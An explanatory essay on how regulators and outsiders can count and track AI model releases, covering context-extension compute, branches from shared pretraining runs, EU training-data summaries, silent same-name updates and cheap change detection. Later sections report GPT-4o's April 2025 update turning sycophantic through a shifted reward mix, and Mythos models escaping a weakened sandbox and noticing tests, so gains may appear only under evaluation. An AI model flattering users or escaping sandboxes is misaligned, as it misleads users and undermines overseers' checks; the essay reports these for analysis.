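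Extending DeepSeek-V3's context took about five times as much chip time per token as pretraining did. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours and context extension took 119,000, or 4.5% as many. The report does not give the extension's token count, but DeepSeek's later page for V3.1 gives the factors by which it enlarged the extension's two phases, which imply about 63 billion tokens in each original phase. The extension therefore had 0.9% as many tokens as pretraining. V3 has only 37 billion active parameters, so the computation that grows with sequence length is a large share of the total. Some of the difference may also come from chips running less efficiently on long sequences.

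For V3.1, DeepSeek went back to the original V3 base checkpoint and repeated the context extension on a larger scale, with 630 billion tokens at 32K and 209 billion at 128K. That is 5.7% as many tokens as V3's pretraining used. If tokens of each length took as much chip time as they had for V3, the extension took between 470,000 and 790,000 chip-hours, or 18% to 30% of V3's pretraining. The range is wide because DeepSeek doesn't say how the 119,000 chip-hours of V3's own extension were divided between the 32K and 128K phases. The one-third criterion doesn't apply because DeepSeek was extending its own model, but an outsider that did the same work would be much closer to one-third than the token count suggests.

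V3.1's "long context extension" was continued pretraining on long documents. It did not lengthen the context window, which was already 128K in V3. The name of a training stage is therefore a poor guide to its effects.

Cursor followed the same order for Composer 2, training mainly at a context length of 32k tokens and then for a shorter phase at 256k. Without token counts, outsiders can't calculate the ratio for the 256k phase.

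### Extensions with no training, and extensions that need a new design

At one end, some developers only rescale. Alibaba trained Qwen2 on sequences of 32K tokens and used YaRN to offer a 128K window, according to *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024). According to the survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), MiniMax, another Chinese developer, trained MiniMax-01 on sequences of up to a million tokens and lists a window of four million. In both cases the window is four times the longest training sequence.

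In harder cases, a developer may have to change the attention mechanism, because rescaling RoPE only helps the layers that use it. The model in *SpectralShift* mixes ordinary attention with linear attention, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The researchers raised the RoPE base for the ordinary layers, but had to rescale some of the weights directly in the linear ones. They also trained different blocks of weights at different rates. They then continued pretraining the 32K version on 10 billion tokens. About a quarter of those tokens came from sequences longer than 32K, and most of the rest was ordinary mid-training text.

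That is more intervention than *ChatQA 2* needed but about the same amount of training. Replacing full attention in an existing model would take much more, because its weights were trained only with every earlier token in view. Developers aiming at a million tokens may prefer to pretrain a new model. DeepSeek did more than lengthen V3's context for its million-token generation, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). One of these models can't be V3 with a longer window, because NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* page lists it at 304 billion parameters and V3 has 671 billion.

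### Is the extended model new?

The case for calling it new is that some tasks need the whole input at once. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) describes a small model meant to write reports from records of web research that were too long for Qwen3-4B's window of 40,960 tokens. The developers used YaRN to extend the window to 65,536 tokens, then fine-tuned the model at that length on 2,500 examples, five times each. The resulting model could read a full investigation, which the original could not. The fine-tuning used at most 820 million tokens, if every example filled the window, which is less than a 40,000th of what Alibaba used for pretraining.

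Such a small ratio doesn't prove that the change was small. Whether an agent finishes a job that takes hours may depend on how much of its record it can keep in view. A safety evaluator who had tested the short-context version on long tasks would have seen it fail for a reason that no longer applied to the long-context version.

There is also a good case that the model is the same. Training on a few billion tokens of long documents adds little knowledge to a model already trained on trillions. Meta's first test for a finished stage was that the model's short-input scores had returned to their earlier level, so it was deliberately trying to keep the old model intact. The LLaMA models with squeezed positions did relatively well within their original window. On this evidence, extension mostly changes how much of an input the model can use, not what it knows or how well it reasons about short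 texts.

DeepSeek-V3.1's scores changed a lot, but they don't establish that it is a counterexample, because the effect of the 839 billion tokens can't be separated from that of post-training. Compared with the V3 release of March 2025, and without its optional reasoning mode, it rose from 29.3 to 54.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual and from 68.4 to 74.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it fell from 51.3 to 49.8. DeepSeek credits the gains in tool use and agent tasks to post-training and gives no scores for the model before that stage.

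The advertised window is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is new, because models often cannot use all of the length they accept. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024), researchers gave Llama 3 its own technical report and asked how many stages of long-context training it had gone through. The model described the stages without giving the number, while a version the researchers had adjusted correctly answered six. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026), researchers found that failures on long inputs differ by task, so a model may find a sentence planted in a 100K-token input and still fail at other tasks of the same length.

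Whether a longer context window makes a model new depends on whether the model can now do something useful with long inputs that it couldn't do before. A higher limit isn't enough, because anyone can raise it by editing a configuration file, even if the model then ignores everything past the old limit. Checking for a new ability requires tests at the full length on several kinds of task, and Meta's search for a planted sentence is about the easiest of them.

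A context extension would rarely meet the threshold in the European guidelines, even if an outsider did it. The *ChatQA 2* extension would have a compute ratio of about 0.002 on a 70-billion-parameter model, even counting the longer sequences in full, which is far below the threshold of one third. In California, a developer's framework could classify a large gain on long tasks as a substantial modification, regardless of how much compute it took.

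## Are several releases from one pretraining run one model or many?

When several releases branch from one pretraining run, each release's compute total includes everything spent on that run before it branched off, so adding the totals counts the shared compute more than once. Developers group releases very differently in the EU's published training summaries. Google covers at least eight named models with one summary, while Anthropic mostly publishes one summary per release.

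### What annealing does

Branches often leave the trunk at mid-training, when developers anneal the model, meaning that they lower the learning rate toward zero.

A high learning rate lets the weights move a long way, but it also keeps them from settling. Each batch is only a small sample of text, so each step contains some random error. Suppose a model had a single weight w, with its best value at 0 and an error of ½aw². If the random part of each slope estimate has variance σ², the weight never comes to rest at a constant learning rate η. It jitters around 0, and the average extra error is about

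η × σ² ÷ 4

Halving the learning rate therefore halves the extra error. Real networks are far more complicated, but this is the basic reason a model improves when its developer anneals the learning rate. It also means a checkpoint from the middle of a run performs worse than it would after a short annealing run.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes the learning rate schedule that the OLMo team at the Allen Institute for AI used for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The rate rose for 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. For the 7B model, the team planned a curve that would reach a tenth of the peak after 5 trillion tokens, but cut it off at about 4 trillion, when the rate was still roughly a fifth of the peak. Mid-training then lowered the rate linearly to zero.

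Other developers hold the learning rate constant for most of the run. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers kept the rate at its peak until about 20 trillion tokens, then lowered it almost to zero while training on a higher-quality mix of text. The prediction error dropped sharply at that point. The developers attribute the drop to the change of data, though some of it may only mean that the new text was easier to predict.

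A constant learning rate makes branching easier because a developer can copy any checkpoint, decay the learning rate on the copy to produce a release, and keep training the original. A cosine schedule requires the developer to choose the end point in advance.

Training can also continue after annealing. The developers of the German-English model raised the learning rate again, to a hundredth of its peak, and trained for 2,000 more steps on sequences of about a million tokens. This stage used about 100 billion tokens, 0.5% as many as the plateau stage, though each token takes much more compute at that length.

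### Why developers branch

The main reason is that a branch takes far less training than a second trunk. The table shows how the OLMo team divided its training tokens. Each of the three model sizes had its own trunk, because further training alone doesn't turn a 7-billion-parameter model into a 32-billion-parameter one.

| Model | Trunk | Annealing branches | Total | Added-compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
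| OLMo 2 7B | 3.90 trillion | 3 × 50 billion | 4.05 trillion | 0.04 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.00 trillion | 3 × 100 billion, 1 × 300 billion | 5.60 trillion | 0.12 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.06 trillion | 3 × 100 billion, 1 × 300 billion | 6.66 trillion | 0.10 |

The branches for each size started from the same trunk and used the same kind of data in different random orders. The team then averaged the branches' weights to produce one release. The longest path through the 13B model's training covered 5.3 trillion tokens, so no copy was trained on all 5.6 trillion. The higher figure is still the right one for cumulative compute, as with Olmo 3's merged runs.

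Developers can also use branches to test data with little compute. The OLMo team ran short annealing runs on individual data sources, which it calls micro-annealing, to decide which to include in the full mix. The released weights do not descend from these test branches. Many of these runs would probably not count under the European Commission's exemption for failed experiments.

Ettinger and colleagues made several Olmo 3 releases from one base model. The three 32B releases share roughly their first 5.8 trillion tokens of training.

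### Sharing out the trunk's compute

The shared part of Olmo 3 32B's training took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The Think, Instruct and RL-Zero versions each have a cumulative total of at least that much. Adding the three totals gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP because it counts the shared training three times, although the Allen Institute did it only once.

Dividing the trunk's compute among the releases to avoid this, at about 0.37 × 10^24 FLOP each, would be a mistake for any rule that uses compute to estimate ability. Instruct would be just as capable if the developers had never released Think, yet its assigned compute would be higher. A developer could also get under a legal threshold by releasing more products. If two releases share a trunk of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, an even split puts each at 9 × 10^24, just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

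The appropriate total depends on the purpose of the count:

- Cumulative compute per release is a rough guide to what each set of weights can do, so it suits safety rules.
- The family total, with the trunk counted once, shows how much computing the developer used, so it suits estimates of cost or energy.

The lifecycle rule makes this less clear in Europe, because it treats all of a provider's releases from one run as the same model. Suppose a shared pretraining run took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a provider made two releases from it, each with a further 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Each release took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the two together took 1.1 × 10^25, counting the shared run once, which is above the EU threshold. The better reading is probably that neither release crosses it, since the further training of one adds nothing to the abilities of the other. The Commission doesn't discuss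 what to do when one legal "model" consists of two sets of weights with different training histories.

### DeepSeek-V2 and its coding model

A model can also branch off from a pretraining run long before the run ends, then train on more tokens than it had seen before the split. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) at DeepSeek made DeepSeek-Coder-V2 by taking an intermediate checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 and continuing its pretraining on 6 trillion more tokens.

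The branch that produced DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was long for a branch. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports that Code Llama's developers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 on 500 billion to 1 trillion tokens of code, and that DeepSeek trained its own previous coding model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. The DeepSeek-Coder-V2 branch used 6 trillion, three times as many as the whole pretraining of that earlier model.

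Let s be the number of tokens V2 had seen when the coding model branched off, and t the number it had seen by the end of pretraining. The table gives the formulas and an example where s is 4 trillion and t is 8 trillion. These round numbers are illustrative, not DeepSeek's figures.

| Quantity | Formula (trillions of tokens) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2, cumulative | t | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, cumulative | s + 6 | 10 |
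| Both models, trunk counted once | t + 6 | 14 |
| Sum of the two cumulative totals | t + s + 6 | 18 |

The misleading sum is too high by exactly s, which is 29% in the example. This error is larger when a branch splits off later. The coding model ends up with more training than V2 whenever V2 had fewer than 6 trillion tokens left to train on when they split.

### Does an early branch have a base model?

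Usually, as with Cursor's Composer 2, a developer starts from a finished model, so the base is obvious. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 instead started from an intermediate checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 and got nothing from V2's later training, so the two are more like siblings than parent and child. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, lists that checkpoint as the starting point and calls the coding model's inheritance "arguable".

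There is a base in the technical sense, since the checkpoint was a working set of weights. But it was a stage in a run and not a product, so it probably had no safety tests or documentation of its own. The added-compute ratio then has two possible denominators:

- Using the checkpoint, the ratio is 6 ÷ s, or 1.5 in the example.
- Using the finished V2, the ratio is 6 ÷ t, or 0.75 in the example.

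For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a one-third test would give the same result whether the added training is compared with the training of the finished V2 or of the checkpoint. Measured against the finished model, the ratio is above one third unless V2's pretraining took 18 trillion tokens or more, and measured against the checkpoint it can only be higher. The European test doesn't apply in any case, because DeepSeek did both the original and the added training.

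The choice does matter for smaller branches, which outsiders can make from published checkpoints such as the thousands the OLMo team has released. If an outsider takes the 13B model after 2 trillion tokens and trains it on 1 trillion tokens of medical text, the ratio is 0.5 measured against the checkpoint, which makes the outsider a provider, but 0.18 measured against the finished model's 5.6 trillion tokens, which leaves the outsider with no provider duties.

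The Commission would probably use the finished model's compute as the denominator, because of its lifecycle rule. But that would include training the outsider never received, and the outsider's ratio would fall if the Allen Institute resumed work on the trunk. The checkpoint's compute is a better denominator because the outsider started from that checkpoint. It also gives a branch that leaves very early a huge ratio, as it should, because such a branch is nearly the same as training from scratch.

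An even earlier branch could start below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to identify a general-purpose model. The 13B model had used about 8 × 10^22 FLOP after 1 trillion tokens, and an outsider who continued training it to 2.5 trillion would pass that level. It would make sense to treat that outsider as the developer of a new model with full duties, not as a modifier who has to document only the changes. The Commission doesn't discuss this case.

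### What the EU asks developers to declare

Since outsiders rarely know where a closed model's branch began, they depend on what its developer tells them. The training summaries that the AI Act requires are the most direct source, because developers have to identify the model each summary covers. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has three relevant fields:

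- "Versioned model name(s)" must give a unique identifier for every model or version covered.
- "Model dependencies" must name any general-purpose model, already on the EU market, that the developer modified to make this one.
- "Date of placement" must give a date for each model or version.

One training-data summary may cover several models or versions if its content would be the same for all of them. If the content differs and the releases derive from a model already on the market, each release can have a short summary of its own extra data with a link to the original. A provider that trains its own model on further data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material.

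Versions of one model can have separate summaries, and different models can share one, so the number of summaries a developer publishes doesn't establish how many models it has under the law.

Another gap is that the dependencies field covers only models that were already on the EU market, so a developer that branches from an unreleased checkpoint has nothing to declare. If DeepSeek made a coding model today the way it made DeepSeek-Coder-V2, it could truthfully leave the field empty even though the model shared trillions of training tokens with another product.

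### How OpenAI groups its releases

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that GPT-5.2 "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model" and that the information in the summary also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". OpenAI uses the same wording in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

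| Model | On the EU market | Date of summary | Latest training data | Models named as sources of synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | August 2025 | GPT-5, o-series, GPT-4 family |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | February 2026 | GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 |

OpenAI declares these as three separate lifecycles. The declaration is fairly credible for GPT-5.2 because it goes against the company's interest in one respect. OpenAI could have claimed the 2027 deadline if it had presented GPT-5.2 as an update of a model it sold before August 2025.

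The published data can't confirm it, however. OpenAI puts the text for all three models in the open-ended category of more than 10 trillion tokens, which doesn't show how much they share. The later data dates would fit a new pretraining run, but also continued pretraining or post-training on recent material. The declaration would also fit a shared trunk that OpenAI never released. Using GPT-5.4 to write training text for GPT-5.5 doesn't make GPT-5.4 a dependency, since the template treats synthetic data separately from modification.

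OpenAI doesn't list the later releases that each summary covers, so outsiders have to infer them. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, lists published summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. The list includes summaries for GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.6 Luna, but none for the main GPT-5.4 model, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) classifies Luna as a new model, not a fine-tuned one.

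One possible reason the small models have summaries and the larger ones don't is that GPT-5.4 belongs to GPT-5.2's lifecycle and GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.5's, while Nano and Luna came from separate, smaller pretraining runs. In that case, the three products called GPT-5.6 would come from at least two pretraining runs. Terra is harder to place because it costs half as much as Sol and may be a different size.

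This is a guess, because OpenAI has not disclosed the size, architecture or training methods of the GPT-5.6 models, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) raises another possibility, that Luna is the base model for Sol. That seems less likely. Luna costs a fifth as much as Sol to use, which suggests that it is smaller, and developers don't normally get a larger model by training a smaller one further.

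If GPT-5.4 belongs to GPT-5.2's lifecycle, the GPT-5.2 summary may be out of date. OpenAI dated the summary July 2026, after GPT-5.4 was on the market, but the latest training data it covers is from August 2025. Either GPT-5.4 was trained on no significant newer data, or the summary describes only the original release.

### How Google, Anthropic and Mistral do it

Google groups its releases by family in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers "the Gemini 3 Pro family". Google treats Gemini 3 Pro as a new model and every later member as "based on" it. The named members include Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which is not part of its EU paperwork, also lists Gemini 3 Pro as the model's dependency.

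"Based on" may not mean further training of the same weights. Google uses the phrase again in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemma 4 family, whose members have names such as E2B, 12B and 26B A4B. If these names refer to parameter counts, the models can't all have been made simply by training the same weights further. Google might have distilled the smaller ones from a larger one, or trained them separately with the same recipe.

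Google could defend the grouping under the Commission's broad reading of "model", which covers distillation. But because a parent's training compute doesn't count toward a model distilled from it, two members of one family could count as the same model under the lifecycle rule but have unrelated compute totals.

Anthropic's training summaries follow individual releases more closely. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers only that model and gives its dependencies as "Not applicable". AIAL lists separate Anthropic summaries for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but a single one for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. This fits Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, which describes them as two configurations of one model with different safeguards, so the two names don't stand for two training branches.

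The French developer Mistral also publishes separate summaries, including one for each of the three sizes of Ministral 3, which Google would presumably have covered in one family document. AIAL reports that Anthropic's and Mistral's separate summaries often show important differences between models in the same family, including their release dates. Google gives one date, November 2025, for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, although the template asks for the date of each version.

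A summary for each release is more useful to someone who wants to know which model used their work, but it doesn't establish lineage. "Not applicable" is consistent with Opus 5 having its own pretraining run or branching from an unreleased Anthropic checkpoint.

### Which summaries are missing?

Providers must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market. In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 after 2 August 2025 without proper summaries. OpenAI and Google had put short descriptions of their data in model cards, and Mistral had included a section in its technical documentation. Warso and Keller suggested that the companies were waiting for someone else to go first, since the Commission couldn't enforce the duty until August 2026.

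Later evidence supports much of this complaint. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Dick Blankvoort, Harshvardhan Pandit and Maximilian Gahntz report finding only five summaries from any developer by 12 January 2026, after what they call an exhaustive search. The first versions of OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro are each dated more than seven months after the model's release. By 7 August 2026, AIAL had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing. Its tracker later showed 80 found and 46 missing.

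Some of those 46 depend on how one counts models. AIAL accepts that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if Luna were its base, but plans to treat such cases as separate models, partly because it considers both to carry systemic risk. The Commission's lifecycle rule has no such exception, since systemic risk adds duties to a model but does not make it a separate model. AIAL also lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as missing, although Google says it belongs to the Gemini 3 Pro family.

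GPT-5 is the hardest case. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began, and AIAL lists its summary as neither published nor missing. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 from scratch, the summary was due on the day of release. If OpenAI continued the pretraining run of a model already on the EU market, the lifecycle rule gives it until August 2027. OpenAI mentions GPT-5 in the GPT-5.2 summary only as a source of synthetic data, which doesn't show whether OpenAI trained GPT-5 from scratch.

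## What changes when a deployed model is updated under the same name?

Each release compared so far had its own name, so outsiders could at least ask whether it needed a separate training summary. Developers also update models that customers are already using, without renaming them. Under the European lifecycle rule, the updated version still counts as the same model, and users may never learn that the weights changed.

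### Aliases, snapshots and redirects

A program that uses a hosted model sends requests to an endpoint, an address that the provider runs, and names the model in each request. If the name refers to a dated snapshot, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, customers expect the provider to keep serving the same checkpoint. An alias points to whichever snapshot the provider currently prefers. Some providers also redirect requests for one model to another.

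A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same format but is a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company dropped dates from its model IDs starting with the 4.6 generation, and people often wrongly assume that an undated ID leads to the latest version. Anthropic says it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing ID and releases any update under a new one. But its older aliases do move to new snapshots, and in 2025 Anthropic's *Models overview* told customers that this typically happened within a week of a snapshot's release.

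OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, all under the same name, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Redirecting requests from one model to another can change more than an update does. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites two entries from the changelog of Together AI, a company that hosts open models. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Going by the names, the replacement has twice as many parameters, so Mistral can't have made it just by training the old model further. Six days earlier, Together AI had redirected DeepSeek's V3 release of March 2025 to V3.1. By DeepSeek's own scores, this gave customers a much better coding model, even if they didn't notice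 the switch.

| Name | What it leads to | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's IDs from Claude 4.6 on | One fixed snapshot | The new version gets a new ID |
| Anthropic's aliases for earlier models | The newest dated snapshot | The alias moves |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2024–2025 | The version OpenAI was serving | Users got the new version automatically |
| Redirected models at Together AI | A different model | Together AI lists the redirect in its changelog |

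Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour either. Anthropic's promise doesn't cover the surrounding infrastructure, including the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers that block some of them, and the logic that picks each token. Anthropic says that if a model's behaviour changes under a stable ID, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone found them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The same year, xAI's Grok misbehaved on X three times because someone had changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before every conversation.

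### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described one GPT-4o update in unusual detail because it went wrong. The company started rolling out the new version on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

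For each update of this kind, developers run new post-training on a pretrained base model, using several reward signals to score its responses during reinforcement learning. They test many small adjustments separately, then combine them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

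OpenAI thinks that each change looked beneficial alone but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simple model shows how that can happen. Suppose there are only two signals:

score = w × (main signal) + (1 − w) × (user feedback)

Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights. If the main signal's weight, w, is 0.8, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If w falls to 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour it. The ranking flips when user feedback makes up more than a third of the score, so a moderate change in the mix can reverse what the model learns.

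OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave their response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

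The user trial was a weak check for this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to get good ratings. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would be expected to do well.

By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the effect without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with different instructions, and the old weights again.

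OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted its release notes had said too little. It now says there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and that it will describe the known limitations of incremental updates too.

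Any rule that relies on compute handles this case poorly. OpenAI has not said how much compute the update used, but a round of post-training aimed at personality presumably used very little compared with GPT-4o's pretraining. The update changed the mix of rewards, which can't be detected from a compute figure.

### Two checkpoints called Mythos Preview

An unchanged name can also make safety evaluations confusing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has evaluated two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10.

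One checkpoint succeeded 3 times and the other 6, but ten attempts each are too few to show that the success rate doubled. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two checkpoints were equally good. If the 9 successes were divided at random between the two groups of ten attempts, the split would be 6 to 3 or more uneven about 37% of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they conclude that two rates differ.

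If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 45 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so those 90 attempts could use up to 9 billion tokens. Small samples also limit comparisons between models. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts too, so on this range alone the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint is not clearly better.

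The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, a range no model had finished before. This suggests that it was stronger but isn't conclusive either, since a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 21% of the time even if the older checkpoint had failed all ten of its own attempts. Epoch AI, which combined several cyber benchmarks into one index, also distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from a much stronger April 2026 version, though these may not be the two checkpoints AISI tested.

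AISI concludes that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do. That seems right, although the results from its own attack ranges support this less firmly than the headline numbers suggest. In practice, the name "Mythos Preview" doesn't identify which checkpoint AISI tested. Epoch AI says that Anthropic released the stronger version to its Project Glasswing partners, so anyone who relied on results for the early checkpoint would have underestimated the model in use. Nobody can apply a rule about when developers must repeat their own tests without knowing which checkpoint a result belongs to.

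### One model under two names

Anthropic has also done the reverse, releasing what it describes as the same underlying model under two names. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it describes as "sharing identical model weights". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that only vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences get Mythos 5.1.

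Fable's classifiers block high-risk requests, such as writing software that exploits a security flaw, and most biology research tasks. Mythos relaxes some of these limits. Their training is the same, so a compute record for one would also cover the other. But a safety assessment can't treat them alike, because a Mythos user can do much more with the same weights. In its system card for the pair, Anthropic tests Mythos to find out what the weights can do and Fable to find out what the public will experience, and notes which one it used for each test.

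A customer who chooses Fable 5.2, released in November, may get answers from three sets of weights, because another model answers when Fable blocks a request. Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Claude Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Anthropic fixes the weights behind each model ID, but it counts safety classifiers among the infrastructure that can change. This matters for Fable because the classifiers are most of what separates it from Mythos. Customers can be confident that the weights behind Fable 5.1 won't change, but seemingly not that it will keep refusing the same requests. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

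The update from 5.1 to 5.2 also shows that a small change in version number can come with a large change in behaviour. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment), and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. With that many scenarios, the gap is too large to be due to chance. However, Help Net Security also reports that the 5.2 models said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, so some of the improvement may appear only in tests.

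### How outsiders detect a silent change

Someone outside the company can't compare weights, so they can only send the same inputs at different times and check whether the outputs still come from the same distribution. This is hard because a hosted model can give different answers to identical requests even when nothing has changed. Providers often choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and those probabilities vary slightly with the hardware and with the other requests the chips are processing.

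Early attempts to detect hidden changes used ordinary benchmarks. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared versions of ChatGPT this way, which took thousands of queries. People still cite the study as evidence of silent drift, but the versions it compared were openly different, so it did not detect a hidden change. A later project called DailyBench ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

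Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a far cheaper method. Some providers return the log-probabilities of the likeliest next tokens, meaning the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them. The test works like this:

1. Send the single letter "x" ten times, ask for one token of output each time, and record the log-probabilities.
2. Do the same at a later date.
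3. For each token, take the average log-probability in each batch and the difference between the two averages. The test score is the mean size of these differences.
4. Shuffle all twenty responses into two random groups many times. If random groups rarely produce a score as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

Log-probability tracking was tested on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters and 290 altered copies of them. Some copies had received as little as one step of fine-tuning on one example, and others had lost some of their weights or had random noise added. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, against 0.878 for a test based on algebra questions and 0.670 for a test that compares whole responses.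 The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap a lot, so the gain in overall accuracy is doubtful, but log-probability tracking is much cheaper. Checking one model every hour for a year would cost $0.14, against $332 with the algebra questions.

They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. At that frequency, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms per endpoint each year, many more than the likely number of real changes, so they reported a change only if the score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected open-weight models.

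None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. At the average rate, about six would have changed, and the chance of seeing none would be around 0.3%. This is decent evidence that OpenAI keeps the models it offers to programmers more stable than most hosts do, but it doesn't apply to the ChatGPT app, where the April update happened.

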